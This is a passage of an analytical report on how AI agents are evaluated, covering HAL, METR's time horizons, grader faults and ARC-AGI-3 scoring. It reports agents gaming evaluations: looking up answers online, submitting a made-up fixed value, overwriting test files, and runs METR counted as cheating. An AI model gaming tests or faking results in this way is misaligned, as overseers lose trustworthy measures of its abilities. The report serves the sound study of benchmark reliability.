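HAL scores only the end result of each attempt, whereas LEAPBench scores the whole path to it. To find out how agents got their results, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which language models search logs for specified kinds of behavior. They applied it to 1,634 logs from three benchmarks and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

Some agents had cheated. In eight cases on AssistantBench, the agent found the official answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, a talk by team member Kirgis (2025), gives two examples of cheating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw the benchmark's dataset in its web search results, opened the page and found the answer. DeepSeek V3, which had to reproduce a paper's results, failed to render a file and answered with a made-up fixed value.

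Other agents failed for reasons that had little to do with ability. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent encountered at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On AssistantBench, where agents are instructed not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it was not confident enough. The scores also don't reflect how serious a failure is. An agent that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that leaks a customer's credit card details. The logs also showed agents booking flights with the wrong card.

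Through the logs, Kapoor and colleagues also found a mistake in the evaluation itself. One harness that came with the official TAU-bench benchmark included real test tasks among the worked examples it showed the model. Judged by the scores alone, the agents would have seemed competent. The team discovered the error only after paying for the runs, and threw the results out.

Agents that fixed a failed tool call or a missed instruction during an episode were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. Using an error message to do better is a small case of learning from experience. But the finding is only a correlation, and agents may recover more often on easier tasks, where they would have succeeded anyway.

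Princeton University now counts 26,597 attempts, but the team has since paused adding new models and is working on measures of reliability, such as whether an agent behaves consistently. The newest result it highlights is for CORE-Bench Hard, which it has declared solved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The best result in HAL's original specialised harness is 51.1%, by Opus 4.1, so switching to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by at least 26 points. When the team graded the answers by hand, Opus 4.5's score rose to 95.5%, because the automatic grader had marked correct answers wrong.

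### Graders that accept empty answers

Graders more often err in the agent's favour. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without the ability being tested or fail despite having it. The grading did not reliably distinguish success from failure in seven of the ten. They also repaired an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites.

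| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | an empty reply passes every task that is meant to be impossible | an agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | agents can overwrite the files that test their work | 100% is possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench | tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | about 31 points too high |
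| CVE-Bench | an attack passes if a certain command appears in the log, even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena | irrelevant extra text and some empty replies pass | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | websites have changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The τ-bench case shows how easily this happens. Some passengers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. The grader checks that the booking database has not changed, so an agent that does nothing also passes. The do-nothing agent scored 38%, while an agent that used GPT-4o scored 35%. HAL uses the same airline tasks under the name TAU-bench Airline, and if its grader has this flaw too, its top score of 56% is only 18 points higher than the do-nothing agent's score.

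Small errors can also reorder a leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, where agents could pass 5.2% of tasks with an incorrect fix. These errors put 24% of the top 50 positions in the wrong order.

Faulty graders are a particular danger in tests of learning. Suppose an agent attempts the airline tasks repeatedly, sees its scores and notices that empty replies often pass. Its scores would rise, and wiping its memory would bring them back down. The control described earlier would therefore show that experience caused the improvement, even though the agent had learned nothing about serving passengers.

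### METR's time horizon

HAL reports a separate score for each benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead places many kinds of tasks on a single scale by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this method. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

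To calculate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes an average of the successful times. The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. Success generally becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has a 50% chance at a two-hour task, 80% at a half-hour task and 20% at an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) highlights the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The 80% horizon is the more relevant figure for a company that needs an agent to succeed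 four times in five.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon does not tell us how long an agent can work unattended, because agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

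Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

Horizons have grown very quickly. The reanalysis puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues put o3's at around 110 minutes. METR's data file listed Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the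 horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of seven months.

### Why the longest tasks are the weakest part

METR needs long tasks to measure strong agents, and these are the hardest to obtain. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, 31 of the 228 were eight hours or longer. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. It later warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the best agents.

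Long tasks also give agents more opportunity to cheat. Metavert cites a METR finding that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated such runs. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and R&D World give the figures:

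| Treatment of runs that involved cheating | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

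The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with uncertainty about the human times included. A systematic error in those times could make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the time between doublings stays the same. But the doubling time could be wrong if the error grows with task length, for example because METR's best professionals tended to attempt the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

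### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Even with perfect graders, which of two agents ranks higher can depend on how the evaluator combines their results. Suppose a suite has six short tasks and four long ones. Agent C always solves the short tasks and never the long ones. Agent D solves every task half the time. Each attempt costs $2 for C and $1 for D.

| Scoring rule | Agent C | Agent D |
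|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each task, equal weights | 60% | 50% |
| One attempt, long tasks count double | 43% | 50% |
| Equal spending of $2 per task | 60% | 75% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 60% | 87.5% |
| Success in all three attempts | 60% | 12.5% |

C wins under the first and last rules, and D wins under the others. Doubling the weight of the long tasks lowers C's score to 6 out of 14. METR notes that the trend in its own results also depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

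Under the third rule, D gets two attempts for what C spends on one. D's chance of failing both is a quarter, so it solves 75% of tasks if someone can tell which attempt worked. That is realistic for a program that comes with tests, but not for booking a flight, where a wrong first attempt has already cost the customer money and the last rule is closer to what matters. Evaluators should therefore state the number of attempts, the spending limit and the memory settings. One model got two different scores on ARC-AGI-3 under different memory settings.

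### How much of a difference is noise

In HAL's results for SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% at its high reasoning setting and 68% without it. The suite has 50 tasks, so the difference is two tasks. A different set of 50 tasks, or a second attempt at the same ones, could easily have reversed the order.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If a suite has n tasks and the agent solves a share p of them, an approximate 95% interval is:

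p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

For 36 out of 50, that gives 72% plus or minus 12 points, or about 60% to 84%. If researchers drew many sets of 50 tasks from the same pool and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate. The other setting's interval, about 55% to 81%, overlaps almost completely with this one.

Comparing the two intervals wastes information, though, because both settings faced the same tasks. Some tasks are easy enough for both and some are too hard for both, and neither kind helps to separate them. A paired comparison looks only at the tasks where the results differ. Suppose both settings solved 33 tasks and both failed 13, the high setting alone solved three, and the other alone solved one. (These four numbers are invented, but they match the published totals.)

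| Method | Difference in score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the two scores as unrelated | 4 points | −14 to 22 |
| Compare task by task | 4 points | −4 to 12 |

The paired interval is less than half as wide, but it still includes zero. The two settings had different outcomes on only four tasks, and a fair coin tossed four times lands on the same side at least three times in 10 of 16 cases. If the high setting had won nine such tasks and lost one, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time.

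Pairing can also save a lot of money. With the same pattern of results, distinguishing a four-point difference from zero would take about 190 tasks in a paired comparison and about 1,000 in an unpaired one. An evaluation on Online Mind2Web costs over $450 on average, and Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. HAL publishes its logs, so other researchers can make paired comparisons without paying for new runs.

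Repeating the same tasks only partly substitutes for adding new ones. METR's six attempts per task reduce the effect of luck within each task, but they do not make up for having only 31 long tasks. The reporting standards that Zhu and colleagues recommend include a measure of statistical significance, and none of the ten benchmarks they assessed met all of those standards.

### The case for scoring results alone

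All these methods measure what an agent achieves, but not how much of it the agent learned during the test. For many purposes, achievement is the right thing to measure. An airline that wants its passengers rebooked correctly has no reason to prefer an agent that learns the rules while working over one that already knows them from training. If anything, it should prefer the second, which makes fewer mistakes early on.

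The argument is even stronger for dangerous capabilities. A model that can break into a power company's network is equally dangerous to the company whether it invented the attack or remembered it. An evaluator who subtracted prior competence would give a low score to a model that remembered the attack, and might clear it for release. Developers therefore base safeguards on what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three models in that family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and OpenAI applies matching safeguards. METR could judge GPT-5.6 Sol this way even without a reliable time horizon. According to R&D World, METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

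This argument assumes that the test resembles the situations the agent will face. If the airline's requests look like the benchmark's, the benchmark score is a good guide, and how the agent achieved it hardly matters. For unfamiliar work, it matters a great deal, because knowledge of the old tasks may not carry over. A model that remembers a published attack may be harmless against a system that the attack does not fit, unless it can also work out new ones.

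There are signs that benchmark scores carry over poorly to less standard work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November update had to design new evaluations for AI, and that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful.

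*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance in their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because METR did not measure those horizons directly and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But the error in human completion times that ErnestScribbler considered is too small to explain a factor of 33.

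None of this proves that a measure of learning would predict such work any better. The models may have lacked judgement, or the tasks may have been harder to specify, and an agent that learns quickly could still fail for those reasons. But office work does depend more than benchmark tasks on what a worker has learned about the project. Most professional work relies on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code, which an employee picks up over months, whereas METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. METR's six attempts at each task are independent, so the results cannot show whether an agent would pick up that context.

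## ARC-AGI-3: counting the actions needed to master an unfamiliar game

HAL and METR credit an agent for finishing a task whether it already knew how or worked it out along the way. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to credit only what the agent works out along the way. The agent plays video games it has never seen, with no instructions or stated goal, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people who were also new to the game. It has to discover the rules by playing, whereas SPRING could read the rules of Crafter before its first move.

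The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released the benchmark in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, starts from Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and measures that efficiency by counting actions.

### Why the foundation moved on from grid puzzles

The foundation's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles, each showing a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the foundation kept the puzzles for official scoring private, so memorising the public ones should not have helped.

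The foundation now believes this protection failed. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code without being told it. It also describes how training could prepare a model even for puzzles that nobody has leaked. A developer could ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the model would have practised most of what the private ones contain.

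The colour code shows that Gemini 3 was trained on ARC material, but not how much this raised any score. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concede in *ARC Prize 2025* that they cannot measure the effect or tell whether it was accidental or deliberate.

The foundation's answer was to make the private tasks unlike the public ones as well as secret. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three sets:

| Set | Games | Purpose |
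|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | show people and developers what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | score companies' models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks |
| Fully private | 55 | score entries to the foundation's prize competition |

Most ARC-AGI-3 games are private, with more than four for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The private games are harder, and few of their mechanics appear in the public set. The foundation keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The drawback of keeping most games private is that outside researchers can examine only the 25 easier ones.

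### How a game works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. A game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a harness for discovering the rules of unfamiliar environments, reports that the public games have six to ten levels each and 183 in total.

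In a game code-named LS20, the player has to discover both the aim and the rules. The aim is to carry a symbol across a map and transform it until it matches the one at the goal. On the second level, the player must rotate the symbol before running out of energy, and each refuelling station works only once. On the third, an object on the map changes the symbol's colour. By the fifth, the marker that rotates the symbol is moving, so the player has to time the contact.

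The first level of every game is an easy tutorial. Later levels get harder by combining what the player has learned with new mechanics, and the designers avoid games that just repeat one mechanic on a bigger map.

The designers assume only that players have what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have by about the age of four. This includes knowing that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go".

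### Keeping out copies and lucky wins

The foundation tests whether two games are different enough by looking for a single program that solves both. If that program is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

This test is lenient. Suppose each separate solution is 100 lines long. The pair fails only if one 100-line program can solve both games, meaning the second game adds nothing to the first. If the two solutions shared 80 lines, a joint program would need about 120 lines, and the pair would pass. The test also compares the games only with each other. The designers try to avoid resemblances to existing video games, but the foundation describes no formal check for that.

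The games also had to be hard to beat by luck, as ARC Prize found when it released three of them early and held a competition. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that random search could beat some of the designs. The winning entry, a small neural network that learned which actions change the picture, completed 18 levels but took 255,964 actions.

For the full benchmark, the foundation's software plays each game at random. It must not beat any level within 50,000 steps, or any level after the tutorial within a million steps. Another program maps the situations a player can reach and estimates how often random play would solve a level, with a limit of once in 10,000 tries. Random play wins the first level of LS20 once in 355 tries, well over this limit, but the foundation accepts occasional lucky wins on tutorial levels.

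### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a San Francisco testing centre. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, once each, for at most 30 minutes. Like the agents, they knew which controls were available but not what the controls did. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people completed every level.

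ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarises the result as "Humans score 100%", which means that some people solved each game, not that most people did. The results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished the game R11L, but only two of 14 finished BP35. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user roughly estimates from the paper's graphs that an average person would score between 40% and 80%.

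The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number did, the foundation uses the slower of the middle two. People who got stuck are left out, so the baseline draws on fewer players as the levels get harder. Only two people completed the ninth and last level of BP35, which is worth 20% of that game's score. The baseline there is the slower player's action count, so an agent's result depends partly on how that person happened to play.

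### The scoring rule

The foundation calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, then:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h ÷ a)²

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on:

game score = Σ (level number × level score) ÷ Σ level numbers

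A second cap limits a game's score to the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over all games.

In an example game with five levels and a baseline of 10 actions on each, an agent completes the first four levels in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions and fails the fifth. Real games have at least six levels, but the foundation's own examples use five.

| Level and weight | Actions | h ÷ a | Squared | Weighted, without squaring | Weighted, with squaring |
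|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 15 | | | | 4.5 (30%) | 2.5 (17%) |

Squaring nearly halves the score. The foundation chose it because giving half marks to an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person would blur the difference between near-human and mediocre play. The levels are weighted because early ones are easy and an agent may pass them by chance.

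The cap on each level prevents one shortcut from dominating the game's score. If people need 20 actions and an agent finds a shortcut that takes two, the squared ratio is 100. The cap on the game prevents speed from making up for a missing level. If the agent in the example had completed each of the first four levels in five actions, its weighted average would be 11.5 ÷ 15, or 77%, but the cap would reduce its score to 10 ÷ 15, or 67%.

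An agent that finishes the game can make up for a slow level by being fast on others, though. If it gets the maximum score on the first four levels, it could take 12 actions on the fifth and still score 99.8% on the game.

Unlike the formula above, the one printed in the paper caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it. This would allow a level score of up to 1.32, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. The text seems to be right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also sets the maximum at 1.15, and *VISTA* (2026) and *OPINE-World* (2026), which describe agents built for these games, both give the official scorer's formula with the cap applied after squaring. The difference affects only agents that beat the human baseline.

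The rule has also changed. ARC Prize (2026) added the squaring and the level weights on 9 March, about two weeks before the launch. On 14 April it raised the level cap from 100% to 115% and switched the baseline from the second-best player to the median one. One unlucky early choice could ruin a player's score on a level under the old baseline, and a player who was far ahead on every level but one still fell short of 100% under the old cap. ARC Prize also replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions that day, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). *Workspace Optimization* (2026) calculates that the human baselines for those 15 games rose by 11% in total, so scores from before and after that date are not comparable.

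### What an action count captures

An agent that doesn't know the rules must use actions to discover them, and one that learns faster needs fewer. Only the first attempt counts, because on a second attempt a player could repeat a solution without learning anything. The action count represents experience in Chollet's ratio. The benchmark is designed to keep prior knowledge low, but it does not measure that knowledge and includes no control run.

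The count includes both the actions an agent spends finding the rules and those it spends carrying out a plan. Suppose an expert could finish a level in 10 actions and two agents each take 30. One agent experiments for 20 actions and then plays perfectly. The other understands the level at once but plans an inefficient route. They get the same score, although the second learned faster.

Something similar happened when Zeng and colleagues removed the planning tool from their agent. The agent entered the fifth level of LS20 with a model of the rules that correctly predicted the result of each of its 252 moves so far. It still took 233 actions to finish the level, while the version with the planning tool took 65. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to planning. Under the squared rule, the version with the tool would score nearly 13 times higher on the level, unless the cap applied.

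The two kinds of action are hard to separate even with much better data. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public games and analysed 144 successful playthroughs. Of the players' actions, 47% pursued a goal, 9% gathered information and 28% did both. After working out all the main rules that a level required, people took another 95 actions on average to finish it, so a large part of the human baseline measures something other than learning.

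The foundation estimates how many actions people spend on exploration by comparing the best first-time playthrough of a level with the shortest one by someone who already knows the game. A similar comparison for agents would test them with and without the rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink et al., 2026) did this with 70 original text-based games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games without the rules and 69 with them, so its main difficulty was discovering the rules. *DiG-bench* also doesn't penalise extra steps, in order to encourage experiments that don't lead directly to the goal. ARC-AGI-3 discourages such experiments, since each one lowers the score. Both choices seem defensible. Experiments often take time or money in real life, but an agent that avoids them may learn less about the game.

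ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count thinking as an action. An agent can reason for an hour between two moves, or write a program that simulates the game and test thousands of routes in it, without raising its action count. The foundation chose actions as its measure because it can count them the same way for people and machines, and because each action carries some risk in real environments. But thinking can partly replace acting, so designers can improve action efficiency somewhat by using more computing power. This resembles Chollet's objection that designers can raise a system's skill with data and prior knowledge.

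General skill at games is also prior competence. An agent trained on text about thousands of video games will guess that a small movable shape is the player and that touching an enemy is bad. Liu and colleagues found comparisons with something outside the game in 26% of the human playthroughs and in 22% of 119 successful playthroughs by LLM agents. One agent compared the game LF52 to peg solitaire, and another used the puzzle Lights Out to understand FT09. People correctly recognised 4% of the rules before the game first demonstrated them, while each of the five agents measured recognised between 7% and 11%. So although the designers have kept out complete solutions, players still bring useful guesses, and the models seem to bring at least as many as people do.

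Battleday and colleagues add that performance on the test depends on vision as well as discovery. They translated five of the ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people did. The foundation denies that reading the grid limits models, noting that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97% with one from Duke University. But that harness lets the model process the grids with its own code, so it may have raised the score by helping the model read them.

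### Scores at launch

All four models that the foundation tested at launch scored below 1% on the semi-private games. *Workspace Optimization* quotes the figures first published, which differ from those in the current version of the paper, from April.

| Model | First published | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
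| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0.10% |

Gemini led in the first set of figures and Opus leads in the second, so the order of the four models is very weak evidence of which is better. The April changes to the scoring rule could only raise a score, so GPT-5.4's drop must have another cause, perhaps revised games or new runs.

A model can complete some levels and still score this low. The first level of a six-level game carries 1/21 of the weight, so even perfect play there earns less than 5%. An agent that completed only the first level of every such game, in three times the human number of actions, would score about 0.5%. Doubling its efficiency would raise that to only about 2%. The squaring and the weights make the score insensitive at the bottom of the scale, and momom2's complaint that it is informative mainly for agents close to human performance seems fair for these early results.

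The foundation also saves money by stopping an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. It considers the effect negligible, because completing the level at that point would earn at most 4% of the marks for it. But the agent also loses its chance at all the later levels. An agent that needed six times the baseline on level 2 of a six-level game, but would then have matched people on everything else, would lose levels 3 to 6, which carry 18/21 of the weight. It is unclear whether this happened to any of the models, but a test of learning should be able to detect a slow start followed by mastery.

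The launch scores are long out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize foundation admits that it had expected models to solve the games but use many more actions than people. In practice, once a leading model understands the mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. If that is typical, the score mostly reflects which levels an agent completes, and the exact action counts add less information than the foundation had hoped.

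### What 160 replays showed

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private games, but these scores don't show what went wrong. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of these two newer models on the public games, along with the models' written reasoning. Its staff wrote down the correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

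The most common problem was that a model saw what an action did but never worked out what it was for. In the game CD82, the player has to rotate a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew which action rotated the bucket by its fourth step and which one applied the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two actions, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, so prior knowledge can lower a score as well as raise it. GPT-5.5 treated LS20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted actions on that theory. In AR25, where pieces move as mirror images, it identified the mirroring but kept returning to ideas from Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

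The most important cases for measuring learning are levels that a model wins without understanding them. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of KA59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, an error that didn't prevent it from winning the level. It scored 2.04% for the whole game. The game has seven levels, and level 1 can earn at most 3.6% at the human pace, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. Opus was not far behind that, so its action count suggested that it had learned quickly. On level 2, which required matching shapes and pushing them, it kept its false theory and never recovered.

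The score can also miss real learning. In AR25, Opus 4.7 recognised the mirrored movement by step 4 and completed the first level. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis. It then invented further rules about punching holes and failed the level, so it received no credit for the discovery.

ARC Prize concludes that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 generated more ideas, including right ones, but didn't commit to any of them. This is plausible from the examples, but ARC Prize doesn't report how often each problem occurred. GPT-5.5 also returned no reasoning in the standard test, so its reasoning was taken from separate runs with a prompt that asked for more explanation. It may have played differently in the runs that produced its score.

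Later agents also formed wrong theories in games they won, so wrong theories alone don't explain the failures. In the 119 successful playthroughs by LLM agents, Liu and colleagues counted 593 times that an agent accepted a false rule, and the agents later corrected 451 of these errors. Opus 4.7, by contrast, never gave up its theory about the click in KA59.

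## One model, two scores: the dispute over memory settings in ARC-AGI-3

After reviewing 160 replays, ARC Prize blamed the failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the models' reasoning. The Decoder repeated this explanation in its headline, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July 2026, OpenAI blamed the low score of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the official harness, which it said kept deleting what the model had worked out. ARC Prize and OpenAI now both accept that memory settings can change a score a great deal, but they disagree about which settings make the better test.

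### What the official harness deleted

In an entry dated 9 July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the model's trouble to two features of the harness.

First, after every action it discarded the model's private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Suppose Sol is playing LS20 and concludes that touching a certain marker rotated its symbol. If its reply contains only the next move, the conclusion is gone by the next turn. Sol can still see the frames from before and after the contact, so it can work out the rule again, but it may have to do so on every move.

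A model can avoid the loss by writing its conclusions into its reply. The official prompt, printed in *ARC-AGI-3*, tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, but doesn't mention that its private reasoning will not. According to OpenAI, Sol's record of past moves came with only brief notes.

The harness also used rolling truncation, dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the conversation could hold at most 42 frames, which would cover fewer moves if some triggered animations. Even the efficient agent mentioned earlier took 65 actions on the fifth level of LS20, so an agent in the official harness would have lost the start of that level by the time it finished, along with any notes it had not copied forward.

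OpenAI ran Sol through its own interface, the Responses API, which keeps the private reasoning in the conversation and summarizes older material (compaction) instead of dropping it (truncation). ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both work this way. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It wrote about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to reinterpret the game on each turn, so extra thinking can't explain the gain. OpenAI gives only the combined effect of the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

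Memory settings matter more in ARC-AGI-3 than in most benchmarks because the agent has to keep the rules it discovers in its context. A harness that deletes part of the context therefore removes some of the learning that the benchmark is supposed to measure. By contrast, an agent that already knows how to fix a common bug can draw on its weights at every step, even if it forgets the previous step.

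The deletions may also have affected ARC Prize's diagnosis in May. GPT-5.5 came up with many ideas and committed to none, roughly as one would expect from a model that loses its reasoning after each move. Forgetting explains Opus 4.7's behavior less well, because it kept its false theory about clicking in KA59 for the rest of the game.

### Scores from different sets of games

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, nearly four times Sol's official result. Five days later, OpenAI published a score of 38.3% for Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported this as a win over Opus 5, although the two models had played different games.

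| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official | semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | reasoning kept, compaction on | public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | official | semi-private | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO | public | 100% |

The public games are easier, as Sol's two official scores illustrate. If OpenAI's settings raised both scores in the same proportion, Sol would get about 22% on the semi-private games, less than Opus 5 got. This is a rough guess because the proportions may differ, but it is enough to show that the 38.3% does not put Sol ahead.

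In August, the chip maker NVIDIA made the same kind of comparison when it announced that its agent system AVO had taken Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100% (NVIDIA, 2026). AVO scored 100% on the 25 public games, where it completed all 183 levels, but the 30% baseline matches Opus 5's score on the semi-private games. AVO probably improved on plain Opus 5 by a wide margin, but not necessarily by 70 points.

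Sol and Opus 5 may not have been tested on equal terms, even though they played the same games through the same harness. The Decoder raises the possibility that ARC Prize tested Sol through an older kind of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

OpenAI also estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The human baseline of 100% leaves out people who got stuck on a level, so Sol's score of 38.3% was much closer to an ordinary player's than a comparison with 100% suggests.

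### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

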